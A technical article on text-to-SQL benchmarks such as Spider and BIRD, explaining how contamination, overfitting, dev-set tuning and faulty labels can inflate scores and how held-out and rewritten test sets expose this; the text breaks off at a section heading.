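# Text-to-SQL Benchmark Contamination and the Test Sets That Reveal It

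## Text-to-SQL benchmarks and the ways a score can be inflated

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard query language for relational databases. For example, a sales manager who cannot write SQL types "how many orders did we ship in March?", and a text-to-SQL system writes the query and fetches the number. Most current systems run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Developers compare their systems on public benchmarks, mainly Spider (2018) and BIRD (2023). A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a database and an agreed answer.

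A high score may mean that a model writes good queries for databases that were not in its training data. It may also mean that the training data contained the test questions, or that the model learned the habits of the people who wrote them. Researchers try to find out which by running the model on a second test that its training could not have prepared it for. A lower score on that test is also ambiguous, because the second test is often harder.

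### A right query and a lucky one

A text-to-SQL system takes a question and a schema, which describes a database's tables, their columns and the links between them. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), expresses the task as finding the query Q with the highest probability Pr(Q | q, S), given question q and schema S. Q is correct if running it returns what the questioner meant to ask for.

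Take a bookshop with two tables. The table `orders` has a row for each order, with the columns `order_id` and `customer`. The table `items` has a row for each book sold, with `order_id` and `price`. Someone asks what Lucas Wyldbore spends on an average order. The benchmark's annotators supply a gold query, the one that counts as correct. It adds up the prices within each order and then averages the totals:

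```sql
SELECT AVG(total) FROM (
  SELECT SUM(items.price) AS total
  FROM orders JOIN items ON orders.order_id = items.order_id
  WHERE orders.customer = 'Lucas Wyldbore'
  GROUP BY orders.order_id);
```

A model might write this instead:

```sql
SELECT AVG(items.price)
FROM orders JOIN items ON orders.order_id = items.order_id
WHERE orders.customer = 'Lucas Wyldbore';
```

The model's query computes the average price of a book, while the gold query computes the average order total. Suppose Lucas placed two orders of one book each, at $12 and $20. Both queries return 16. If the later order also included an $8 book, the gold query would return 20, the mean of 12 and 28, while the model's query would return 13.33. The prices here are invented, but the example comes from *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, an August 2026 post by the AI company Thinking Machines. Every order in the database used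 there had a single line item, so the wrong query passed.

An incorrect query can pass because the usual metric, execution accuracy, compares only query results. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui et al., 2023) defines it as the share of questions for which the model's query and the gold query return identical results on the benchmark's database. The older metric, exact matching, compares the two queries clause by clause, so it rejects a correct query that uses `NOT IN` where the gold query has `EXCEPT`.

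Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, proposed a stricter check, test-suite accuracy, which runs the model's query and the gold query on many databases. They generate an average of 94 neighbours of each gold query, each with one small change, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, replacing 34 with 35, or dropping a condition. They fill the schema with random data 1,000 times and keep a database only if the gold query and some neighbour return different results on it, and no database already kept distinguishes that pair. This leaves about 42 databases per query, and the model's query has to match the gold result on all of them. Matching does not prove that two queries are equivalent, which is undecidable in general, but the suites distinguished more than 99% of the neighbours from the gold query.

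For 21 systems submitted to the Spider leaderboard, checking query results on a single database overstated accuracy by 6.5 points on average and 9.0 at worst. The average was 11.0 points on the hardest group of questions. The ranking of the systems hardly changed overall, so the flaw matters less when comparing two models on one test than when comparing one model across two tests, since errors that are detectable with one test's database may go undetected with the other's.

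Plain execution accuracy is still the main metric on both Spider and BIRD. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring on one fixed database as still the common practice, and presents a tool that generates databases with duplicates and missing values to expose errors that a single database can miss. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that scorers also differ in how they treat extra columns, row order and empty results. This is a reason for caution when comparing scores from different papers.

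### Spider and BIRD

Before Spider, most text-to-SQL datasets used one database for both training and testing. Their makers typically wrote four to ten paraphrases of the question for each SQL query, then split the questions at random, so the same gold query appeared in both the training and test sets. A model could score well by memorising query templates and choosing among them.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built *Spider* to close that loophole. Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours writing 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries for 200 databases in 138 subject areas. About 70 of the databases came from sources such as university courses, SQL tutorials and textbooks, and about 40 came from a website of example data models. The team built the other 90 from Wikipedia tables. They divided the data by database, so all questions about a given database are in the same split.

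The Spider paper also reports how much higher models scored when questions were split at random rather than by database. TypeSQL, the best of the five models on the random split, got 33.0% of test queries exactly right with that split and 8.2% with the database split. SQLNet fell from 18.3% to 12.4%, which put it ahead of TypeSQL on the database split. The random split helped models in two ways. Many of Spider's questions are paraphrases that share a gold query, so the same query could appear in both training and test, and the models had also trained on other questions about the same databases. The scores do not show how much each contributed.

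BIRD, which cost $97,654 to build, came five years later with larger and messier data. Li and colleagues took 32% of its databases from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and 48% from a public repository of relational data in Prague, and built the remaining 20% from open tables. Native English speakers wrote the questions. Two annotators independently wrote SQL for each question, and experts intervened when the results differed. Many questions come with a line of "external knowledge", such as the fact that only accounts of type "OWNER" are eligible for loans.

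| | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written for the benchmark | 10,181 | 12,751 |
| Average rows per database | about 2,000 | about 549,000 |
| Training split | 8,659 questions, 146 databases | 9,428 questions, 69 databases |
| Development split | 1,034 questions, 20 databases | 1,534 questions, 11 databases |
| Test split | 2,147 questions, 40 databases | 1,789 questions, 15 databases |

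(Spider's splits add up to more than 10,181 because the team added 1,659 questions from six older datasets to the training data.)

In both benchmarks, the training and test databases do not overlap, so training on the training split does not leak test data. A statement such as "this model trained on BIRD" therefore doesn't by itself imply contamination. BIRD's organisers also keep the test split private. Developers email their systems to the organisers, who usually return a score within ten days.

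When Li and colleagues published BIRD, GPT-4 scored 54.89% on the hidden test, compared with 92.96% for data engineers and database students. Both scores were achieved with external knowledge supplied alongside the questions; without it, the humans scored 72.37%. Thinking Machines put the top leaderboard score in August 2026 at 82%, about eleven points below the human score with external knowledge. The highest published result in the survey by Dave and colleagues is 81.67%, from Agentar-Scale-SQL.

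That system makes many model calls per question. BIRD also has a track for single trained models, which Google Cloud describes as a way to measure the core model without re-rankers and parallel candidates. In mid-2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2 led with 80.04%, against about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-xhigh and 70.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Thinking Machines has since reported 92.97% for its own model, slightly above the human score. However, that result is from a corrected version of a small public BIRD set, while the humans took the hidden test.

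### What training on a benchmark does

Developers use the training split in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on pairs of questions and gold queries, adjusting its weights to make each successive word of the gold query more probable. In reinforcement learning with an execution reward, the model generates several queries for a question and the training program runs them all. Each query earns a reward of 1 if it returns the gold result and 0 otherwise, and the program adjusts the weights to make the rewarded queries more probable. Many of the strongest leaderboard systems since 2025 rely on the execution reward.

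The bookshop mistake also affects this kind of training, because the lucky query earns full reward and becomes more likely. In a pilot run, Thinking Machines found that 32.8% of positive rewards went to queries that were not fully equivalent to the gold query. Some of those may differ only on data that no real database would hold, so the share of harmful rewards is probably lower, though it is hard to say by how much.

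Either kind of training can change a score greatly. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two open models of about 8 billion parameters, which scored between 76.0% and 82.2% on Spider's test split. DeepSeek V3, a far larger general model, scored 51.5% with three worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned models and DeepSeek V3 scored almost the same on easy questions, but on the hardest group DeepSeek V3 fell to 24.0%, while the weakest fine-tuned model scored 67.8%.

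Fine-tuning may have taught the small models to compose long queries, or it may have taught them what Spider's annotators tend to write. Spider's test split cannot show which, because the same group of students wrote the training and test questions.

### Four routes to an inflated score

A model can score higher on a benchmark than it would on fresh databases for at least four reasons, and a test that exposes one may miss the others.

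Pretraining data can include test items, because LLM developers train on text scraped from the web, where the public splits of Spider and BIRD are available with their gold queries. A model could also have trained extensively on the contents of BIRD's public databases without seeing any BIRD questions, because the databases came from sites that existed before BIRD did. Some researchers suspected that this exposure, rather than skill, explained how well LLMs did at text-to-SQL, so Li and colleagues designed new databases for BIRD's hidden test. They built them from real tabular data, so a few of the values could still have appeared in pretraining data, but the schemas, questions and gold queries were new.

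A model can also overfit to the training split without any leak. Yu and colleagues told Spider's annotators to use one SQL pattern when several were equivalent. They spelled out abbreviated column names as ordinary words, and they excluded vague questions and questions that need knowledge from outside the database. These decisions were reasonable for a dataset in 2018, but they created regularities that a model can learn from the training split and use on the test split. A company's own database will mostly lack these regularities.

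Repeated tuning against a public development set can also inflate a score. Getting a hidden-test score from BIRD takes days, so developers choose prompts, settings and saved model versions by their development scores. Each choice passes some information about the development questions into the system, even though nobody trains on them. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from outside text-to-SQL. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) examined the three top-ranked models of 7 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with thousands of entries. On three benchmarks, all three models scored more than 10 points above what their results on a comparable benchmark outside the ranking would predict. *ConStat* gives selection as the likely cause, because with so many entries, and with developers merging models according to their benchmark scores, the top places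 go partly to models that happen to suit the benchmark.

The last way a model can inflate its score is by learning faulty labels. Annotators make mistakes, and a model trained on their gold queries learns some of those mistakes. If the test set has the same kinds of error, the model is marked right for repeating them and wrong for writing the correct query. The possible gain is large. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, traced over two-thirds of apparent model failures on Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark to flawed labels.

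Only the pretraining route is contamination in the usual sense, meaning that the model was exposed to the questions, gold queries or databases before it was tested on them.

### ConStat: defining contamination by its effect

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination differently, as artificially high benchmark performance that does not generalise, whatever the cause. Their reasons are partly practical. Outsiders rarely see training data, and a developer can hide a leak by training on rephrased questions, which defeats most detectors that look for memorised text. They also argue that benchmark users want to know whether the score predicts anything.

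To apply the definition they need a second benchmark, the reference, and some way to allow for its being harder or easier. They run a set of reference models, 20 in their experiments, on both benchmarks. From these they estimate a function H that converts a reference score into the original-benchmark score at the same rank: a model at the 70th percentile on the reference should land near the 70th percentile on the original. A model is then δ-contaminated if

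original score − H(reference score) > δ.

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference, which converts to an expected 37% on the original benchmark. It actually scores 72% there, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points. Subtracting 60 from 72 without the conversion would have given 12.

What a positive result means depends on the reference, and they distinguish three kinds:

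- Paraphrases of the original items. A model that fails on these has memorised wording, which the authors consider the worst case. For text-to-SQL that means rewriting the questions while leaving databases and gold queries alone.
- New items of the same kind, ideally made by the original procedure. Failure here means that the model knows these particular items but not the type.
- A different benchmark for the same task, such as BIRD for a model tuned on Spider. Failure here is the mildest finding and the hardest to interpret.

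They tested the method on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated. New items detected 98% of them. Paraphrases detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording. The models that were missed had mostly trained on rephrased data or seen the data only once, and accidental exposure is likely to happen in the same ways. For the models that both tests flagged on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the estimated inflation was 2.28 times as large with new items as with paraphrases. A model that passes a paraphrase test may therefore still have a fairly inflated score.

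Using a different benchmark as the reference can instead make inflation look larger than it is. The GSM8K score of Microsoft's small model Phi-2 appeared inflated by 39 points when the reference was MathQA, but Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format caused the gap. GSM8K leaves a model room to write out its reasoning, whereas MathQA requires a single letter, which hurts a small model trained to reason step by step. Text-to-SQL benchmarks differ in comparable ways, such as SQL dialect, schema size, and whether hints come with the question.

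ConStat also measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If Spider was in the pretraining data of every reference model, which seems quite likely for a dataset that has been public since 2018, the inflation the models share becomes part of H and goes undetected.

The effect-based definition covers all four routes, which suits someone choosing a model but not someone who wants to know what inflated a score. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applies ConStat's three-way scheme to text-to-SQL but defines contamination more narrowly, as behaviour consistent with having memorised or nearly memorised benchmark items.

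### The arithmetic of a score gap

Most text-to-SQL studies have too few models to fit anything like H. They report a score gap, which is accuracy on the public benchmark minus accuracy on the held-out or variant test. That gap combines the difference in difficulty between the tests, any inflation, and sampling noise.

A difference in difficulty alone can produce a large gap between benchmark scores. DIN-SQL, a prompting method built on GPT-4, scored 85.3% on Spider and 55.9% on BIRD. BIRD's databases are far larger and its questions rely on outside knowledge, so the 29-point gap can't be read as a measure of leakage. Leakage could still account for some of it, but the two scores alone don't show how much.

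BIRD's development and hidden test sets show that correcting for a difference in difficulty between tests is hard, because the difference varies by model. In September 2023 the organisers repaired errors in the development set. According to the benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, GPT-4's development score rose from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%. Their hidden-test scores were 54.89% and 39.30%. Li and colleagues had trained neither model on BIRD, but GPT-4 scored 5.7 points higher on the hidden test than on the repaired development set, while ChatGPT scored 2.9 points lower. Before the repairs, ChatGPT had also scored higher on the hidden test.

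A better comparison uses the same model before and after training on the public benchmark. Suppose a base model scores 55% on the public test and 45% on the held-out one, and after training on the public training split it scores 70% and 50%. The gap after training is 20 points, but 10 of them were there from the start. The gain was 15 points on the public test and 5 on the held-out test, so about a third of the improvement carried over. In symbols, with P for public, H now for held-out, and 0 and 1 for before and after, the quantity of interest is

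(P₁ − P₀) − (H₁ − H₀).

Whatever makes one test harder than the other for this model appears in both its "before" and its "after" scores, and largely cancels.

It cancels only in part, because the same gain in points removes a different share of the errors depending on the starting score. Going from 85% to 90% removes a third of the remaining errors, while going from 40% to 45% removes a twelfth. A very hard held-out test can also keep gains small whether the training is good or bad. If the base model had already seen the public test in pretraining, that advantage raises both P₀ and P₁, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Comparing gains can therefore reveal overfitting to the training split or the learning of faulty labels, but it reveals little about pretraining exposure.

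Because of sampling noise, a score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is about 1.2 percentage points for the 1,534 questions of BIRD's development set at 70% accuracy, and 3.4 points for a 202-question test at 60%. The gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.6 points (the square root of the summed squares), so it needs to exceed roughly seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Many held-out tests have only about 200 questions because writing good questions for new databases is slow.

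Two models are easier to tell apart when they are tested on the same questions, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. If those make up 10% of the 1,534 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, half what the formula would give for two separate samples.

The same noise also inflates scores when a team tunes on the development set. A team that tries twenty equally good versions of a system and keeps the one with the best development score would gain about two points by luck if the versions erred independently. The real gain is smaller because versions of one system share most of their errors.

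The formula also assumes that questions are independent, but many are about the same database. BIRD's development set has 1,534 questions about only 11 databases, and a model that misreads one schema will miss many of the questions about it. If correctness on two questions about the same database had a correlation of 0.02, the standard error would nearly double, to about 2.3 points. Few papers report intervals that account for this correlation.

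## Spider-trained models on databases from other sources

Until large language models replaced them around 2023, the best text-to-SQL systems were much smaller models, usually called parsers, trained mainly on Spider. Their training data was public and did not include the test questions. So when a parser scored around 70% on Spider and far less on databases from other sources, leaked answers could not explain the difference. The possible causes were overfitting to Spider, harder questions, and gold queries that followed different rules.

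### Splitting by question or by query

In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018), Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues measured how much the datasets before Spider rewarded memorising queries. They cleaned seven existing datasets and added Advising, a set of questions that University of Michigan students might ask about courses. Researchers had usually split such datasets by question, so many queries appeared in both the training and test sets.

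Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed splitting the data by query instead. They replace the names and numbers in each gold query with variables, treat queries that are then identical as one, and randomly assign each distinct query, with all its questions, to training, development or test. "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" have the same query once the course is replaced by a variable, so both questions go into the same set.

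They also built a system that stores the query templates from the training data, picks one for each question, and fills the blanks with words from the question. It cannot create new templates, so it necessarily scores zero on the query split. On the question split, it beat every neural model on Advising and came close on several other datasets. The table compares it with a neural model that generates the query word by word and can copy words from the question. Scores are the percentage of queries that are exactly right.

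| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template system, question split | Neural model, question split | Neural model, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 4 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar (research papers) | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| Academic (research papers) | 1.1 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

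On Advising's query split, 675 of the neural model's 705 outputs matched some other query in the dataset when names were ignored. The model had learned to select from the queries in its training set, which no longer included the correct ones.

The query split is also harder because the model has to combine pieces of SQL in ways that did not appear in training. But the drop on Academic was only 7 points. Its questions all start with "return me" and add one condition after another, and the neural models could recombine such regular parts. Academic also has almost no repeated queries, so its two splits were already similar.

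The query split masks names and numbers but not columns, so two queries with the same structure but different columns can end up on opposite sides of the split. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) prevents this by masking tables and columns as well.

In earlier benchmarks, a model trains and is scored on the same database. Spider tests models on databases they did not see in training, but one team wrote all its questions.

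### Spider parsers on eight older datasets

In *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020) trained one model on Spider and tested it on all eight datasets that Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had cleaned up or created, without training it on any of them. Researchers had previously trained and tested on each dataset separately. Suhr and colleagues also excluded from training the older questions that Spider's makers had added to the Spider training data.

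Their parser used a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, that they pretrained only on Wikipedia and books. They also trained the parser on WikiSQL, a large collection of simple questions about single Wikipedia tables. The parser's input included each database's schema but not its contents. It reached 69.0% execution accuracy on Spider's development set, and it was competitive with the leading systems of the time on Spider's official metric.

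Execution accuracy is misleading on the older datasets because many of their gold queries return nothing. On Restaurants, a program that always returned an empty table would score 51.6%, while the parser scored 45.2%. Suhr and colleagues therefore also report a score on a filtered set. They removed questions whose gold query returns an empty table, a count of zero, or more than one column, and questions whose gold query needs a value that the question does not mention. In Restaurants, for example, a "good" restaurant is one with a rating above 2.5. The filter kept 1,892 of 5,374 questions.

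| Dataset | Questions kept | Questions naming the columns | Accuracy, kept questions | Accuracy, all questions | Always returning an empty table, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider development set | all 1,034 | 72.4% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 4.7% |
| GeoQuery | 532 of 598 | 32.4% | 41.6% | 40.0% | 4.0% |
| IMDB (films) | 107 of 131 | 4.6% | 24.6% | 33.3% | 13.0% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 54 of 128 | 7.0% | 19.8% | 49.2% | 41.4% |
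| Academic | 180 of 196 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 4.1% |
| Restaurants | 27 of 378 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 45.2% | 51.6% |
| Advising | 309 of 2,858 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| ATIS | 289 of 486 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Scholar | 394 of 599 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 9.3% |

Accuracy across all the kept questions is about 15%, and more than three-quarters of the correct answers are on GeoQuery questions. The 3.7% accuracy on Restaurants is one correct answer out of 27 questions.

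Suhr and colleagues then examined 160 wrong answers, 20 from each older dataset. Some answers had several faults, so the shares below overlap.

The most common fault, found in 40% of the errors, was comparing a name with the wrong column. For example, when asked to list "James Bond" directors, the parser looked for a director called James Bond. Training on Spider gives a parser little practice at working out which column a name belongs to. At least 72.4% of Spider's development questions name every column that the query filters on, so a parser can often find the right column by matching words. The same is true of 32.4% of questions in GeoQuery and under 9% in the other seven datasets. The parser also did best on GeoQuery, but eight datasets are too few to support a strong conclusion from this.

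Another 26.9% of errors came from conventions about what to return. For "papers from 2014", the parser returned titles, but Scholar's gold queries return ID numbers, so the answer counted as wrong. Nobody could know this without seeing examples from Scholar. None of the 20 Spider errors that Suhr and colleagues examined was of this kind. Some words also have meanings specific to a dataset. In GeoQuery, the "smallest" city is the one with the fewest people, while the "smallest" state is the one with the least area, although the database stores populations for both.

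Query structure mattered as well. Spider's queries use about 1.7 tables on average, while ATIS's use 6.4, from a database of 32. The parser wrote a simplified form of SQL that leaves the program to work out the joins, and this form can express only 17.3% of ATIS's gold queries. That limit capped the ATIS score, but it can't be the main reason for the failure, because a version of the parser that wrote full SQL also scored 0.8%.

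The paper's most useful result may be its comparison of the parser trained with and without WikiSQL. Without it, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 35.6% on GeoQuery and from 69.0% to 68.4% on Spider. Both versions answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drops. Anyone judging by Spider alone would have seen a gain of 0.6 points from adding WikiSQL and might well have left it out.

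### KaggleDBQA: eight databases with their original column names

The older datasets reflected labelling habits built up over decades. Lee, Polozov and Richardson (2021) built a new test, *KaggleDBQA*, to resemble what a parser would meet in practice. They picked eight databases at random from those on Kaggle that had documentation and a suitable licence. The subjects include wildfires, nuclear power plants and crime in Greater Manchester. They kept the original column names, such as `t_fed_rev` for total federal revenue.

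Twenty annotators, who did not need to know SQL, wrote 400 questions. They saw a description of each column instead of its name, so they could not copy the name into the question. The authors wrote the gold queries and kept 272 of the questions. They set aside the rest, such as those asking for a yes or no or a percentage, because the parsers of the time could not handle them.

Lee and colleagues tested two of the strongest open-source Spider parsers zero-shot, meaning with no further training. RAT-SQL fell from 65.60% on Spider's test set to 13.56%, and EditSQL fell from 53.40% to 11.73%. These are exact-match scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the execution accuracy in Suhr and colleagues' paper. RAT-SQL's lead over EditSQL shrank from 12 points to under 2, but scores this low leave little room for a larger gap.

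They then tried to recover some of the loss. They argued that anyone deploying a parser could spend an hour or two writing examples, so they reserved 30% of the questions for training, between 6 and 16 per database, and tested on the other 185. Fine-tuning RAT-SQL on these examples raised its average to 17.96%, a gain of roughly nine correct answers. This improvement takes little work, but the test had too few questions to establish its size.

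Column descriptions can explain names like `t_fed_rev`, but at first they did not improve accuracy, which was 17.55% with them and 17.96% without. Spider has no column descriptions, so Lee and colleagues had retrained the parser on Spider with artificial ones. These only restated the column and table names, so the parser did not have to use them during training. When the parser was also trained on the other seven Kaggle databases, whose descriptions contain real information, accuracy rose to 26.77%, compared with 22.82% when it was trained on those databases without descriptions.

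Rewriting the obscure names in plain English raised accuracy from 17.96% to 23.09% with the same in-domain training. Even with readable names, descriptions and both kinds of extra training, the parser reached only 27.83%.

Unreadable column names account for about 5 points of the roughly 50-point gap. The rest is harder to attribute to specific causes. KaggleDBQA's queries are more complex than Spider's on average, which would lower any parser's score, but many of the errors resemble those in the older datasets. In a sample of 80 errors, about a third returned the wrong column and about a third missed a condition. For one question about nuclear plants "in preparation", the parser did not match that phrase to the status "Under Construction".

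### ScienceBenchmark: three research databases

*ScienceBenchmark* (Zhang, Deriu and colleagues, 2023) moved much further from Spider's subject matter, which includes pets and concerts. It used three scientific databases: CORDIS, which covers research projects funded by the European Union; SDSS, a survey of stars and galaxies; and OncoMX, which covers cancer biomarkers. SDSS has column names such as `z`, for redshift, and its questions often require arithmetic on measurements. The benchmark included only part of SDSS because the full tables, one of which has 804 columns, would not fit in the models' input.

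About 20 people worked on the questions. Scientists wrote questions they would want answered, SQL specialists wrote the queries, and the scientists checked the results. Each database got 100 question-query pairs for training and 100 for testing.

A hundred examples is not many for training a parser, so Zhang and colleagues generated more. They blanked out the tables, columns and values in the expert training queries and refilled the blanks at random from the same database, with a few rules to keep the results sensible, such as never averaging an ID number. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, wrote eight candidate questions for each new query, and a program kept the one or two nearest in meaning to the group as a whole. This produced between 1,065 and 2,061 pairs per database. Experts checked 100 pairs from each database and found that the question matched the query in 75% to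 83% of them.

The researchers tested three parsers: ValueNet, T5-Large and SmBoP. Parsers of this kind reached about 70% on Spider. The table shows the range across the three, with two general language models for comparison. All figures are execution accuracy.

| Training data or prompt | CORDIS | SDSS | OncoMX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsers: Spider only | 12–16% | 5–8% | 11–19% |
| Parsers: Spider and 100 expert pairs | 20% | 6–11% | 32–44% |
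| Parsers: Spider and generated pairs | 23–31% | 12–18% | 20–27% |
| Parsers: Spider and both | 21–35% | 15–21% | 35–56% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 57% | 29% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 57% | 33% | 55% |
| LLaMA2 70B, no examples | 6% | 0% | 11% |

With 100 questions per test, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so chance could explain the small differences but not the large ones. T5-Large rose from 11% to 56% on OncoMX after training on 1,165 pairs from that database, so it could evidently produce many of the queries once it had seen the database in training.

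Those pairs may have taught the parser what the columns mean, or they may have taught it how this group of experts writes queries, which would also help on the test because the same experts wrote it. The generated pairs have the same problem because they reuse the experts' templates. Domain adaptation with a small training set always mixes the two. This hardly matters to someone deploying a parser, who wants both, but it matters to anyone who takes the recovered points as a measure of missing domain knowledge.

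Difficulty alone does not explain the Spider-trained parsers' low scores on CORDIS. They answered 12% to 16% of the questions, while GPT-3.5 answered 57% without any examples, so most of the questions could be answered from the prompt. But GPT-3.5 was also a far larger model, and its pretraining data may have included material about these public databases. It never scored above 33% on SDSS, so those questions were probably hard for any model of the time.

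### Faulty labels on both sides

Wrong gold queries could also create a gap, because they make correct answers count as errors. The older datasets had many. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found 30 ATIS queries with an ambiguous mix of AND and OR, questions about papers from 2015 whose gold query had no date condition, and "more than 5" written as `> 4`.

Hundreds of wrong gold queries had been corrected before Suhr and colleagues used the data. The filter, which dropped queries that returned empty results, probably removed others. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) found that an empty result is a good sign of a wrong gold query, at least in Spider. Plain label errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop Suhr and colleagues measured. Conventions explain more, but even if every answer with an ambiguous output column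 had counted as right, nearly three-quarters of the errors would remain.

Spider's own labels also contain errors. *GBV-SQL* (2025) describes a manual review of one system's 220 failures on Spider's development set, in which three graduate students attributed 183 to errors in the benchmark and 37 to the system. If similar errors lowered the 2020 parsers' scores on Spider, the parsers' true drop was larger than the published one. But a parser trained on Spider may have learned to repeat some of the errors and gained points from them.

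KaggleDBQA was the third benchmark in the label audit by Alrashed and colleagues. They attributed a high share of a recent model's failures to flawed labels, but that model makes few genuine mistakes, so the share can't be applied to RAT-SQL, which failed on about 86% of the questions.

### Later scores on the same datasets

The scores from 2020 and 2021 are out of date. *Adapt and Decompose* (Arora, Bhaisaheb and colleagues, 2023) lists execution accuracy on KaggleDBQA for newer Spider-trained models, the best of which reached 34.9%. Part of the rise from RAT-SQL's 13.56% comes from the change of metric, since the earlier figure measured exact match.

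Their list also includes models trained on UNITE, a larger mix of text-to-SQL datasets. On KaggleDBQA, Picard scored 29.8% after training on Spider and 36.8% after training on UNITE, and T5-3B rose from 26.8% to 33.8%. A third model, RASAT, fell from 27.6% to 26.8%. Two of the three results suggest, as the WikiSQL comparison did in 2020, that training on Spider alone had held the models back. But KaggleDBQA has only 185 questions, so a 7-point gain is only about two standard errors.

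Arora and colleagues' own method adapts a general language model without any human-written examples from the target database. They take a few Spider queries that together cover all the SQL operations, ask the model to write queries of similar structure for the new database, and then ask it to write a question for each. Adding these pairs to the prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 21.11% to 30.56%, and also breaking each question into parts raised it to 38.04%. Without examples, this GPT-3.5 model scored below the Spider-trained models, the reverse of the order on ScienceBenchmark. A general model's advantage outside Spider evidently depended on the database and the prompt.

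Training on Spider still gives a model a large advantage on Spider itself. In *SQLoom* (2026), fine-tuning raised the score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 62.9% to 88.7% on the development set. That was 13.4 points above the best general model tested without examples, which was 138 times larger. The fine-tuned model lost at most 0.6 points on altered versions of Spider's questions. KaggleDBQA and ScienceBenchmark also remain in use. *From Questions to Queries* (2025) tests a multi-agent system on KaggleDBQA, and Snowflake used ScienceBenchmark as one of six tests of its 2025 model Arctic-Text2SQL-R1.

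## Rewritten Spider questions

Tests such as KaggleDBQA change the schema, phrasing, query structures and labelling conventions at once, so a low score on them has many possible causes. Rewriting Spider's own questions while keeping its databases is more controlled. Four test sets made mainly this way are still in regular use: Spider-Syn, Spider-Realistic, Spider-DK and Dr.Spider. All four start from Spider's development split, because the test split was hidden at the time.

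The table shows one question from each set and how a leading parser scored on the original and altered questions. PICARD is a version of Google's T5 model fine-tuned on Spider, with a checker that rejects invalid SQL as the model writes it.

| Test set | Spider question | Altered question | Parser | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Syn | Which courses are taught on days MTW? | Which curriculum are taught on days MTW? | RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% |
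| Spider-Realistic | How many pets have a greater weight than 10? | How many pets are over 10 lbs? | RAT-SQL with BERT | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| Spider-DK | Compute the average age of dogs. | Compute the average age of abandoned dogs. | RAT-SQL with BERT | 73.3% | 40.9% |
| Dr.Spider | Show the name of teachers aged either 32 or 33? | Which teachers are aged either 32 or 33. | PICARD | 76.6% | 65.9% |

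The Spider-Syn and Spider-DK scores are exact match and the other two are execution accuracy, so the sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable.

### Synonyms and missing column names

*Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen et al., 2021) introduced Spider-Syn, which uses synonyms to replace the words in Spider's questions that refer to tables, columns or, in a few cases, stored values. Four computer science graduate students chose the synonyms separately for each subject area, since a safe substitution in one database can be wrong in another. "Country" can usually replace "nationality", but not if the database also records where people were born. The students left "id", "name", "age" and "year" alone. They reviewed one another's substitutions, and native English speakers then reviewed them again. The substitutions changed 873 of the 1,034 development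 questions, usually by a word or two. The four parsers tested on Spider-Syn lost between 21 and 29 points.

Spider-Realistic is smaller. Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, picked 508 questions whose queries compare a column with a value or use one for something like sorting. The first author then rewrote all of them himself to remove or paraphrase the column names. He kept the names of the columns that the query returns. The share of questions that explicitly name every column compared with a value fell from 39.2% to 1.8%. (Suhr and colleagues' figure of 72.4% for Spider is higher because it also counts questions with no such column.)

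RAT-SQL's 10-point drop on Spider-Realistic may overstate the effect of the rewriting. Its baseline score of 72.3% is for Spider's whole development split, while Deng and colleagues chose the 508 Spider-Realistic questions from the more complex part of that split.

### Word matching as a shortcut

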